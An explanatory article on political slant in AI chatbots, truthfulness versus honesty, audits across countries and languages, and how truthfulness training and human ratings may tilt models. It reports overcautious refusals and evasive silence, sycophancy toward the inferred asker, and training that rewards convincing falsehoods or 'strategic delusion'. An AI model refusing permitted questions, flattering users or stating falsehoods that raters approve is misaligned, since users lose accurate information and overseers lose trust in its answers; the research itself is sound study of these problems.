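# Opinionated and truth-tuned AI systems and their effects on public discourse

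## What is the worry about opinionated or truth-tuned AI?

AI chatbots are programs, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, that answer questions in ordinary prose. People ask them political, moral and factual questions, and one chatbot may answer millions of people in much the same way. Researchers worry about two properties of these systems. A chatbot may be opinionated, meaning that it takes a side where informed people disagree. Or it may be truth-tuned, meaning that its developer has trained it to give answers that people or other programs rate as true. Truth-tuning could make a chatbot less opinionated, but that depends on which answers are rated as true and on how much of a political question has a true answer.

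### One question, four replies

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether the minimum wage should rise. The chatbot could say yes, because low-paid workers need the money and few jobs would be lost. It could lay out the arguments and evidence on each side, or decline to discuss the question. Or it could seem only to give information, but discuss rents, and firms that raised pay and kept their staff, while leaving out firms that cut hours. Every sentence in that last answer may be accurate, and a reader would still come away leaning towards a rise.

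The minimum wage is a *contested question*, one on which informed people disagree because the evidence is unsettled or their values differ. An *opinionated model* (the model is the trained program underneath the chatbot) takes a side on such questions, either openly, as in the verdict, or through framing and selection, as in the one-sided account. *Slant* is a consistent tilt towards one side in wording, emphasis or selection, so a single lopsided paragraph is little evidence of it. Slant can exist even when every statement is accurate. Researchers mainly look at the *default response*, the answer a model gives when nobody has told it to take a side. *Neutrality* means not favouring a side on a contested question. The survey of the debate is the obvious candidate for a neutral answer, though researchers define neutrality in several competing ways.

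AI systems seem to state political opinions openly only rarely. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a study by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, sent election questions through the accounts of 160 recruited ChatGPT users in five states just before the November midterms. Two AI judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote. The partisan differences between answers were small and seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. If that preliminary result holds, a search for declared opinions alone will miss most of these differences.

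### How far "tell the truth" goes

The debate over the minimum wage involves settled facts, unsettled facts and values. The US federal minimum rose to $7.25 an hour in July 2009, which is settled. How many jobs a given rise would eliminate in a given region is also a factual question, but economists have published conflicting estimates for decades. People also disagree about how much extra unemployment, if any, is acceptable in exchange for better pay for those who keep their jobs.

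An instruction to tell the truth works well on settled facts, because a checker can compare the model's answer with the record. It also helps on unsettled facts, where being truthful means reporting the range of estimates and claiming no more confidence than the evidence allows. A model is well *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. If such a model gives a hundred answers at 90% confidence, about ninety of them will be right.

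An instruction to be truthful does not settle disputes of value. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) adopts a minimal, common-sense view of truth, on which "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. On this view, "the minimum wage ought to rise" is true if and only if the minimum wage ought to rise, which does not help a developer decide what the model should say. Even if there are moral truths, there is no agreed procedure for checking a model's answers against them, and a rater who marks the verdict "true" has recorded little more than agreement. People also disagree about where the factual part of a question ends. Someone with strong views on wages may regard the effect on jobs as settled long ago, in their favour.

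### Truthfulness and honesty

Everyday speech runs these two words together. *Truthfulness* is saying only what is true, whatever the speaker believes. *Honesty* is saying only what one believes, whether or not it is true. Evans and colleagues separate them with a diagram of an AI system that states "It's a bird" about something in the sky. If the thing is a bird, the statement is truthful. If the system believes that it is a bird, the statement is honest, even when the thing is a plane. A third property, being undeluded, links belief to the world. For every statement S:

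- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then the system believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful. Honesty alone does not guarantee truthfulness, because a sincere system can be wrong about everything.

Evans and colleagues would rather hold AI to a standard of truthfulness than one of honesty, for two main reasons. First, checking truthfulness means comparing a statement with the world, whereas checking honesty requires knowing what the system believes, and it is unclear whether present systems have beliefs in any useful sense. Second, an honesty standard leaves a loophole. If training rewards a system both for being honest and for stating some convenient falsehood, the system can do both by coming to believe the falsehood, which they call "strategic delusion".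 A developer could even cause this deliberately.

Their definition is deliberately narrow. A *broadly* truthful system would also avoid misleading people with true statements, be clear and informative, and be open about the limits of its knowledge. Evans and colleagues think all of that is desirable but too vague to enforce, so their proposed standards target only falsehoods. The one-sided account of wages passes because it contains no falsehoods. A refusal also passes, since they acknowledge that a system that makes no statements trivially satisfies the definition. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, also points out that there are many ways to deceive people using only true facts.

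### How training works, and where opinions can enter

Developers build a chatbot in stages. They begin with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and a vast collection of text. Training repeatedly adjusts the numbers so that the network gets better at predicting the next word. The resulting model can continue almost any passage plausibly, and it imitates what people write, including their mistakes. Evans and colleagues report that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, would still sometimes repeat that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, even when a user had prompted it to be accurate. The model can pick up opinions in the same way, since its predictions will reflect views that are common in the text. Developers also influence the mix of views when they decide which sources to include or filter out.

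The next stage turns the predictor into an assistant. People compare replies and mark the better one. Developers then train a *reward model* to predict those choices and adjust the chatbot so that its replies score highly. Some developers have a model do part of the rating, using written principles. Opinions can enter through the choice of raters, the instructions or principles they follow, and the reward model's mistakes, since training pushes the chatbot towards whatever the reward model overrates. Raters can also reward *perceived truthfulness*, how true an answer seems to them, rather than how true it is. If raters like to hear their own views, the method will also reward *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. Companies further affect what the user reads by adding standing instructions, web search and, in some products, a memory of the user's earlier conversations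 to the finished model.

### Four possible harms

The simplest worry to state is that a chatbot can repeat the same error to a great many people in private. When a columnist gets the employment figures wrong, some readers write in to correct them, and readers also see other columnists' work. Evans and colleagues add that a conversational system could tell falsehoods to the people who know least about a topic and the truth to those who know more, so that nobody able to spot the error sees it. Users do notice some errors. Of the Americans who ever get news from chatbots, 57% told the Pew Research Center that they come across inaccurate information there at least sometimes (Haner, 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*), but they could not report the errors they missed.

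Slant is a different harm, because fact-checking will not catch it. If a popular chatbot always opens with the case for a higher minimum wage and mentions the objections only in passing, average opinion could drift without anyone believing anything false.

*Homogenisation* is a loss of variety in the opinions or expressions across a population, as distinct from a shift in their average. Suppose half the public favours a minimum wage of $10 an hour and half favours $20. If everyone settles on $15, variety is lost even though the average stays the same. Adding $2 to everyone's figure would raise the average without reducing variety. Variety matters because the accepted view is sometimes wrong, and someone has to hold the better one. Evans and colleagues take seriously the danger that a fixed arbiter of truth would lead to an "ossification" of human beliefs. A sycophantic chatbot might instead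 confirm what each user already thinks and leave the public more divided.

The last harm is the loss of *epistemic autonomy*, a person's ability to form beliefs through their own reasoning and their own choice of whom to trust. Deferring to others is not harmful in itself, and most people take their doctor's word about antibiotics. It becomes harmful when someone can no longer say why they hold a view, or has no way to notice when the source is wrong.

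These harms can occur separately, and fixing one may worsen another. A chatbot that was accurate, free of slant and universally trusted would eliminate the first two but might well make the other two worse.

### The opposite worry

A developer who acted on all these concerns could produce a model too timid to be useful, and timidity also misleads readers. One form is *false balance*, which presents two positions as equally supported when the evidence clearly favours one. A chatbot that gave equal room to the claim that vaccines cause autism and to the research that refutes it would leave its reader worse informed than a blunt answer would. Another form is evasive silence, which on the wage question would mean withholding even the fact that the federal minimum wage is $7.25.

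Stray imagines a developer who measures how far conversations with a model shift people's voting intentions, and trains the model until the shift is zero. This training doesn't distinguish between good and bad reasons for changing one's mind, so the model would work against both, hiding important information or lying if necessary. Stray writes that where one side really has the better facts and arguments, "they *should* persuade".

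Evans and colleagues describe a target with two parts. A system's statements should be more likely to be true, and the system should be more likely to state any given truth when asked. They compare these to soundness and completeness in logic. An overly cautious model makes fewer false statements by withholding truths that people ask for.

### How many people ask chatbots about politics?

Estimates of how many US adults use AI for information about the 2026 elections range from 8% to 40%, and CITP attributes the range to how the question is asked. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports the low figure, from a mid-October Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,273 adults whether they were using chatbots for information on those elections. The high figure, from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center, is for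 the much broader category of people who have used AI for election-related information. An AP-NORC poll in October 2026 included intentions as well as actual use, and 21% of adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. A Change Research poll in May, the basis of *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, asked only about plans to use chatbots and found that 15% of voters intended to seek political information from them.

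Pew's figures on getting news from chatbots show how much a question's wording can affect the answers. In 2025 Pew offered a scale from "often" to "never", and 25% of adults chose something other than "never". In February 2026 Pew asked a yes-or-no question, and 13% said they used chatbots to get news, as Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues reported in *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). In August Pew went back to the scale, and the share was 35%, according to Haner's figures. People who get news this way "rarely" probably tend to answer "no" to a yes-or-no question, since use surely did not halve and then nearly triple within a year or so.

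The 8% of American adults who use AI chatbots for election information are still about 20 million people. Of these, 76% wanted candidates' positions, 71% wanted to check something they had heard or read, and 40% wanted suggestions on how to decide whom to vote for, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a local news report on the Pew survey. The last group is roughly 3% of all adults. Records of real conversations also suggest that most requests are practical. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) classified 4.30 million publicly available conversations from 2023 to 2025 and found political content in 3.9%. The users asked for information, drafts and help with documents far more often than they stated opinions. They were not a representative sample of the public, so the percentage can't be generalized to all chatbot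 users. But OpenAI counted about 18 billion ChatGPT messages a week in July 2025, and if only 1% were political, that would be 180 million a week.

All these figures may miss the most common way people encounter AI-written information. Search engines now place AI summaries above their results, and 77% of US adults come across them at least sometimes (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*). In the February survey, 60% said they read them. Someone who truthfully tells Pew they have never used a chatbot may still have read an AI summary about a candidate.

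## Do today's models hold political opinions, and do they share them?

Most current chatbots score left of centre on political questionnaires, and rival companies' models give similar answers. The tilt shrinks or disappears when researchers give the models real ballots or ordinary writing tasks. Researchers measure the positions a model expresses through an *audit*, in which they give it a fixed set of political questions or tasks and score the answers. No audit can settle whether a model "holds" an opinion as a person does, but researchers can check whether the position stays the same when they change the task, the language or the person asking.

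### Four ways to audit a model

The oldest method is to give models questionnaires written for people. The Political Compass Test, for example, scores agreement or disagreement with 62 statements on two axes, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. In 2023 Hartmann and colleagues placed ChatGPT in the left-libertarian quadrant. That year Santurkar and colleagues found that leading models' answers to Pew survey questions were closer to those of educated, liberal Americans than to those of the general public. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, recount this early work and find the same lean in six newer models.

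Questionnaires are easy to run, and models' answers can be compared with those of human respondents. But some models choose an option because of its place in the list. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) shuffled the options so that these models would score near the centre, and the larger models still showed a left-libertarian tendency.

A more basic objection is that a forced choice can produce an opinion the model would never otherwise express. A model that may reply only "agree" or "disagree" has to take a side, even if it would give an ordinary user a survey of the arguments. Rozado (2025) made this point in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* about a literature that includes his own work. CITP's finding that ChatGPT almost never told people how to vote supports the objection. A forced choice may still show which way a model leans, and that lean could affect what it emphasises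 in a longer answer, but researchers have to test that separately.

Some auditors use voting-advice questionnaires, which voters in many countries fill in before an election to see which party they agree with. These provide a better basis for comparison because the parties' own positions are on record, so auditors can compare a model with actual parties. Other auditors use votes in parliament. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) gives models only the operative clauses of a motion, because the preamble often contains persuasive language.

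Open writing tasks avoid forced choice and come closer to everyday use. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) combined 3,916 request templates from real conversations, such as "write a blog about", with 212 political issues. A second model sorted each response on a five-step scale from "only pro" to "only con". The eight models tested, all from 2024, were closer to Democratic than Republican voters on 17 of the 20 issues for which the team had voter data. These results depend on the model that did the sorting.

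The last method is to ask people which way the models' answers slant. Westwood, Hall and Grimmer showed Americans answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, without naming the models, and collected 180,126 ratings from 10,007 people. They concluded that both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as tilted towards Democratic views, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that raters saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Because these ratings measure how an answer comes across to readers, they can't show whether it left out an argument the readers had never heard.

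Human ratings also help check the AI judges that most large audits use. Hall writes in *AI's Political Architecture* that models frequently grade slant differently than Americans do. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning.

### Swiss questionnaires and Swiss ballots

If models had stable political positions, two good instruments should give roughly the same result. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, tested this in Switzerland. The first instrument was Smartvote, a voting-advice questionnaire. Barmettler used 67 of its questions, including whether the country should introduce a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Sixty-six models answered "yes", "rather yes", "rather no" or "no", which Barmettler coded as 100, 75, 25 and 0.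 He compared them with 184 elected members of the National Council, the larger chamber of parliament, using this score:

Agreement = 100 × (1 − average squared difference ÷ 100²)

A model that answers "yes" to a question scores 93.75 for agreement with a politician who answered "rather yes" and 0 with one who answered "no". Agreement was generally highest with the Social Democrats and the Greens and lowest with the right-wing Swiss People's Party. Across eight flagship models, the average correlation between a party's left-right position and its agreement with the model was −0.77.

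In a second test, Barmettler gave the flagship models the official summaries of 48 federal referendum questions from 2021 to 2026, asked for a yes or no on each, and compared the answers with the parties' voting recommendations. The average correlation moved to +0.34, and five of the eight models now agreed most with Die Mitte, a centrist party. The models had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with Die Mitte on Smartvote, but they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more than with the Social Democrats on the referenda. A model's political position on Smartvote did not predict which way it leaned on the referenda, though a test of only eight models could have missed a moderate relationship.

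Barmettler favours the explanation that models are cautious about change. Left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that rejects more proposals once it sees a specific bill will move from the left towards the centre. This fits two models very well. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, voted no on 45 of the 48 questions and the French model Mistral on 40, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. The explanation is less convincing for the other six, which split their votes roughly evenly between yes and no.

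The contrast in the title is also too neat. A minimum wage of 4,000 francs is a concrete policy rather than an abstract principle, and the two instruments differ in their answer scales and in what they use to represent a party. Barmettler argues that the change of scale alone could not reverse the pattern. Memorisation is harder to rule out, because GPT-5.4 matched the popular result on 97.9% of the votes and its training data may have covered many of them. Barmettler replies that knowing the results would not make a model agree with any particular party. But centre parties tend to be on the winning side in Switzerland, so a model that repeated the results would tend to agree with them. Accuracy did not drop significantly on votes held after each model's release, but for two of the models this comparison rested on just eight later votes each.

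### Sweden and Denmark

In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) adapted the IssueBench method to the Swedish election of September 2026. They combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks and three framings (neutral, positive and negative), and collected 148,302 texts from six models. On the neutral prompts, all six were closest to the Social Democrats, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant. Chalmers University of Technology's press release on the study, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), identifies Grok as the exception.

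A model can end up in the "middle" here even if many of its texts are one-sided. The team scored each model's texts from −2 (against) to +2 (for) and each party's position as −2, −1, +1 or +2. A model that wrote perfectly balanced text on every issue would score 0 throughout, so it would be between 1 and 2 points from every party. All 48 distances in the study fall between 1.45 and 1.92. OpenAI's GPT wrote balanced text on 77 of the 107 issues. Grok and the Chinese model DeepSeek more often wrote one-sided text in favour of the proposal, but their scores average out across proposals from left and right.

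The wording of the prompts explains some of that support. Even the "neutral" version included the proposal, as in a request for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. No model wrote mainly against any of the 107 proposals. The other five models averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act. These proposals would move policy in opposite directions, so the models seem to have supported whatever the prompt proposed.

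Grok scored −0.46 and +1.92 on the same two proposals. Both scores are conservative, so compliance with the wording can't explain them. Grok also supported making health and school staff report undocumented migrants (+1.22), while the other models averaged close to zero. Over all issues, however, it was as close to the Social Democrats as to the centre-right Moderates. It differed on migration, crime and gender, which a single overall score doesn't show. The team had not finished checking its AI classifier against human coders, so small differences between models deserve little weight.

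Danish results look more like those from the Swiss questionnaire. For the research brief *Who would ChatGPT vote for and why should we care?* (2026), Stephanie Brandl of the University of Copenhagen and two colleagues gave several leading models the statements from Danish candidate tests. All the models came out at or left of the centre, close to the Social Democrats and The Alternative, a green party. The team then built fictitious voters from real candidates' answers and asked chatbots which party each should choose. The chatbots recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance disproportionately often, and some never recommended the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats as a first choice. The three favoured parties belong to the far left, the centre and the free-market right, so a general lean to the left can't explain the pattern, and even a model with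 a centrist average position could give a voter poor advice.

### The language and the asker

Most of these audits used one language at a time. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, November 2026) compared 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics, using about 74,000 passages. In each language and on each topic, each model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten in response to a neutral request. The team then measured where the neutral passages fell between the other two sets. Because each model's own passages set the two extremes, the method doesn't impose an outside definition of the centre.

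The neutral point varied by language. Language, topic and model together explained only 12% of the variation. The other 88% was between passages on the same topic in the same language from the same model, mostly because the prompts were worded differently. Within the explained part, language accounted for 62% and the choice of model for 12%. No language was more conservative on every topic, and two languages that diverged on one topic could converge or swap places on another. Each language had only one set of translated phrases, so some of the language effect may come from the translations.

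In Barmettler's ballots, some models answered much more consistently across languages than others. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four Swiss national languages on 97.9% of the votes, while Mistral did so on only 50%.

A model's score on a political questionnaire also depends partly on who the model assumes is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel found that their six models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 70–77% of 500 highly partisan survey questions. When the prompt introduced the asker as a conservative Republican, the share fell to 14–43%. Introducing the asker as an academic researcher changed almost nothing, perhaps because the models already assumed one. Asked who had sent the questionnaire without an introduction, they named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of replies. A model's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence for that explanation, but the measured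 shift in answers does not rely on such accounts.

### Do models lean left?

The claim that models lean left describes most models' questionnaire answers well. The lean appears on American, Swiss and Danish questionnaires, and American readers of both parties notice a similar slant in models' ordinary prose. In a *Washington Post* test reported in June 2026, most chatbots mainly gave arguments associated with the left, and ChatGPT did so in 80% of its answers, according to the Israeli news site Walla (2026). *AI Has An Opinion And It Usually Leans Left* (2026), an account of the test by the Texas radio station KTRH, also describes a consistent tilt on hot-button questions.

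The phrase does not describe a fixed ideology. The lean did not carry over to the Swiss ballots, and in Sweden it was too small to distinguish from chance. Differences between countries partly explain this. Bruinsma and colleagues point out that Sweden is generally to the left of the United States on matters such as taxes and welfare, so a text that looks centrist in Sweden may look left-wing in the United States.

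A model's politics can also change between versions, and Grok is the clearest case. In May 2025 the Polarization Research Lab reported that Americans saw OpenAI's models as the most slanted. By late summer, according to Hall, they rated Grok the furthest left. A year later Grok was the conservative outlier in Sweden. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, compared two releases directly and found that Grok 4.3 leaned significantly more conservative than Grok 3. For people who chose a chatbot for its politics in 2025, those politics may have since changed.

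Researchers also disagree about how much models differ from one another. Barmettler found no effect of a model's country of origin or of whether it was openly released. Sakhawat and colleagues found that closed models scored markedly higher than open ones on cultural progressivism. These findings can both be right, because a difference confined to cultural questions can be hard to see in a general left–right score. In 2024, Röttger and colleagues found a similarly narrow difference. The Chinese model Qwen matched other models on most issues but wrote more favourably about China's political system.

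### Refusals and softened language

A model can also treat two sides unequally by declining to answer. On the Swiss ballots, Gemini refused 98% of the questions when given the short German summary, so Barmettler left it out of the main comparison. It refused only 13% when given the full German text with arguments for and against. Grok instead refused more often with longer texts, especially in French. No obvious principle of caution would explain both patterns, and a user who gets a refusal has no way to know that a longer question might get an answer.

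Estimates of how often models refuse depend on what counts as a refusal. Bruinsma and colleagues counted texts that declined or avoided the task, which made up 0.9% of the total. Timoneda also counted answers that took no position, which includes a balanced survey of the abortion debate, though many users would consider that a good answer. In Timoneda's 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems, Google's Gemma model took no position on abortion with anyone, while GPT engaged with every user. Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and rarely answered anyone else. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems held the same position regardless of who asked.

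Models can also refuse to argue one side more often than the other. Amayuelas and colleagues found that models declined to write the case against a position 2.9 times as often as the case for it, although three of the 11 models accounted for most of this. Even when the models wrote both, an AI judge rated 14.5% of the pairs as uneven. The imbalance was worst on gender, immigration and climate change. In every model it usually favoured the supporting side, which on those topics meant support for gender policies, migration and environmental policies.

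Models may also tone down what parties say. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, gave three models statements of party positions from the 2025 German and Dutch elections and asked them to explain where each party stood. Three AI judges checked the answers for praise, condemnation, loaded language and other faults. The models did very well on impartiality overall, scoring about 98% in the German test. They scored lowest on softening parties' rhetoric, which affected the German far-right AfD the most. When the researchers replaced the parties' names with labels such as "Party A", the AfD's score improved the most, which suggests the models were reacting partly to the name.

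A voter who reads such a summary may learn the AfD's policy correctly and still underestimate how radical the party sounds. The evidence for this softening is weaker than for the other findings. The judges disagreed about softening more than about any other aspect of impartiality, and in the Dutch test the pattern appeared only when the models answered in English, and was half as strong. The researchers had also used AI to standardise the party statements, which made them longer and more intense, so some of the apparent softening may have brought the language back towards the original.

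### Asking a second chatbot

Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer can ask another company's model, but how much a matching answer should reassure them depends on how independent the two models' errors are. Suppose a factual question has two equally likely answers and each model is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree, they are right in 64 cases out of 68, or about 94%. If the second model always repeats the first one's errors, their shared answer is still right only 80% of the time.

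Models from different companies tend to give similar answers to political questions. Barmettler compared the flagships of 19 model families on the Smartvote questionnaire and found an average agreement of 92.3%, compared with 88.6% between politicians of the same party. Barmettler calls this a "diversity illusion", since the many brands on the market take much the same position on this questionnaire. Models should agree on settled facts, but on questions of values, their agreement mostly shows that they have similar defaults.

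Disagreement between models is also hard to interpret. Grok may well give a different answer on migration, but the difference alone does not show which model has left something out. It may also come from the wording of the prompt. In the study by Amayuelas and colleagues, replacing one neutral phrase, such as "about" or "regarding", with another moved the neutral point about twice as far as switching models did.

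Users who want to hear the other side may do better to ask for it directly. When Bruinsma and colleagues told the six models to argue against a proposal, each model did so in at least 97% of its texts on average. When told to argue for one, the models did so in 83% to 93% of their texts on average, depending on the model.

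## Does training a model to be truthful give it a political slant?

Training a model to be truthful can give it a political slant, at least in small models. In a 2024 experiment, reward models trained to score true statements above false ones mostly gave left-leaning political statements higher scores than right-leaning ones. The cause is still unclear, though later studies suggest that some of the slant may come from the text used in earlier training. Most chatbots are also trained on ratings of how true an answer seems, which can reward convincing falsehoods. Telling a model to challenge mainstream views doesn't solve the problem, since such an instruction gave Grok a right-leaning slant.

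### An experiment with true and false statements

Researchers already had evidence that models move left during the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. That training aims at helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness together, so any of the three could cause the shift. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay, Brannon and colleagues isolated truthfulness by training reward models only on true and false statements.

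They used four datasets. TruthfulQA contains questions that tempt models to repeat popular falsehoods, FEVER contains claims about people and things taken from Wikipedia, and SciQ contains science questions. For the fourth, the team had GPT-4 and Gemini write 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods. They then paired true statements with false ones. A reward model gives every statement a score r, and training on such pairs normally raises this probability:

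P(true statement preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_true − r_false))

With equal scores the probability is 50%, and a lead of 2 points makes it about 88%. Politics does not enter into the formula.

The team started with three models from Pythia, an open family whose training text is public, ranging from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They paired each model with each of four datasets and trained each of the 12 combinations five times, on different splits of the data. They then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements written by GPT-3.5. Each pair gave a left-wing and a right-wing view of the same topic, in a similar length and style. One pair, for example, contrasted support for a woman's right to choose an abortion with a call to make abortion illegal.

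In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average. The gap was usually wider in the larger models. Three reward models that other developers had trained on ordinary human preferences also favoured left-leaning statements.

The slant varied a good deal by topic. In a regression that pools the 12 combinations, left-leaning statements scored about 0.23 points higher than right-leaning ones on labour unions, but only 0.01 higher on the minimum wage. Right-leaning statements scored 0.15 points higher on the death penalty and 0.03 higher on taxes.

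The result is limited because the team did not use these reward models to train a chatbot, so nobody knows how much of the slant would have reached a user. The Pythia models are also tiny by current standards. And because GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements, it may have phrased one side's views in a style that earns higher scores from reward models. The team checked that the statements expressed the intended political views, but acknowledged that they could not rule out a systematic difference in style.

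### Did politics or style leak into the facts?

If the truthfulness datasets contained political claims, the reward models could have learned a slant directly from them. Fulay and colleagues searched the datasets for political keywords and read the matches by hand. About 2% of TruthfulQA had some political content, as did less than 1% of each of the other datasets. Only a few examples had a possible leaning, such as a question whose correct answer was that human actions are the main cause of recent global warming. A second search, in which GPT-3.5 checked 1,000 examples from each dataset, also found very little. The team removed the political examples before training, so the result of 11 out of 12 comes from the cleaned data.

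Style could also produce a political slant. Suppose that false statements in a dataset often contain the word "not", and that right-leaning statements do too. A reward model could then learn to penalise "not", and so score right-leaning statements lower without learning anything about truth. To test for this, the team trained a much simpler model on each dataset, one that looks only at runs of up to three words. On the generated facts, the simple model showed the same political pattern as the neural networks, so style probably explains much of that result. On the other three datasets, the team found no clear relationship. The stronger evidence therefore comes from the nine combinations that used those datasets. Even there, the test can rule out only telltale words and short phrases, and may miss other features of style, such as a scholarly tone.

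Later studies have tested parts of the finding without repeating the original experiment. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) compared base models with versions that developers had tuned to follow instructions, and the tuned versions were further left in all three open model families. This shift fits the MIT result, but the size of the tuned models made little difference, which doesn't fit it. Instruction tuning also teaches a model much besides truthfulness. A direct replication on newer models would be valuable, and the original experiment took only about 20 hours on a graphics processor.

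### Facts, pretraining or flawed data?

One possible explanation for the slant is that the facts favour the left on some issues, but the topic results fit it poorly. For example, a model that learns climate science might give higher scores to statements that take it for granted, which in the United States come mostly from the left. Yet among the truth-trained models, the gap on climate change was 0.07 points, close to the general gap of 0.05, while the gap on labour unions was more than three times as large. Opinions about unions depend at least as much on values as on settled facts.

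The same puzzle comes up outside the laboratory. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, cite observational evidence that AI assistants rate social media posts by Republicans as less accurate. The ratings alone cannot show whether the assistants are slanted or the posts really differ in accuracy. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that aligned models are bound to lean left. That claim is hard to reconcile with the reversal on the death penalty or the centrist votes that models cast on the Swiss ballots.

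The slant may instead come from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. If much of the careful, factual prose in that text comes from people who also hold left-leaning views, the model may learn to associate the two. Rewarding factual statements would then also raise the scores of left-leaning ones, even where no fact supports them. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) classified a large sample of the text Pythia was trained on. They found 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, although the great majority were neither. Across eight policy issues and three model families, the stances in the training text correlated strongly with the stances the models expressed (r = 0.88). This doesn't prove that the text caused the models' stances, because the team did not retrain any model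 on a different mix of text.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) showed in a controlled experiment, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, that reward models keep some values from the model they start from. They trained reward models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma on identical data, then scored possible one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama versions gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, and the Gemma versions to words about relationships. In one developer's existing reward models, the highest-scoring answers were "freedom" for Llama and "love" for Gemma. The gap between Llama and Gemma versions narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. It took roughly 100,000 human preferences to reduce it substantially, and in another developer's models a large gap remained after more than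 630,000. These differences don't correspond to left and right in politics, so the experiment shows that reward models inherit values but not that this inheritance produced the MIT result.

The slant could also come from flaws in the datasets that the checks for politics and style missed. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that further training shifts a model's score on that test, but that it makes no difference whether the training data are political. If this holds for truthfulness datasets, removing the political examples would not have been enough to prevent a slant.

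AlDahoul and Zaki found that one training recipe created a bias in a model's judgements of truth. They showed models fact-checked claims alongside randomly generated profiles of the person posting, which varied in age, gender, education, job and other details, and used a regression to isolate the effect of the job. After training with an open recipe called Tülu 3, Llama 3.1 70B became slightly more likely to doubt people in lower-status jobs, by less than one percentage point. Meta's own training did not have this effect. In a separate test that changed only the poster's job, none of seven commercial models doubted lower-status posters more. Both recipes made the model better at telling true claims from false ones, so the gain in accuracy did not require the bias.

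Researchers could help separate these explanations by changing the MIT experiment. If the slant comes from pretraining, it should change when they replace Pythia with another base model. If it comes from a flawed dataset, it should change with the dataset. If it comes from the facts themselves, it should remain after both changes. It should also be strongest on statements that people can check against evidence, such as whether investment in clean energy creates jobs, and weak on pure statements of value. Researchers could also train a control model on the same statements with the "true" and "false" labels shuffled. If the control also leaned left, learning to prefer the truth could not be the cause.

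### Ratings reward what seems true

The MIT team could train on correct labels because its datasets included them. Developers have no such labels for most of what people ask a chatbot, so they rely on ratings. A rater who does not know the answer can only judge how true a response seems.

Suppose that violent crime fell last year, but that most people believe it rose. An answer that reports the fall is true but surprising, and it convinces 55% of raters. An answer that reports a rise is false but familiar, and it convinces 70%. A reward model that predicts approval will score the answers 0.55 and 0.70. In the standard method, which Christian and colleagues set out, the probability that the trained chatbot gives an answer is proportional to

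(probability before training) × e^(β × reward)

where β controls how much the reward counts. If the chatbot was equally likely to give either answer before training, and β is 10, it will afterwards give the false one about 4.5 times as often as the true one, or 82% of the time. With β at 20, the share rises to 95%. So a modest difference in approval can become a near-certain falsehood. More raters would only measure the 55% and the 70% more precisely. Giving the raters the crime statistics, and time to read them, could reverse the result.

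The political effect depends on who the raters are. If most of them share an outlook, the answers familiar to them will tend to be those common on their side, and training will reward a slant that none of them intended. This can't explain why the truth-trained models leaned left, since their labels did not come from raters' approval. It may partly explain why the three reward models trained on human preferences leaned left.

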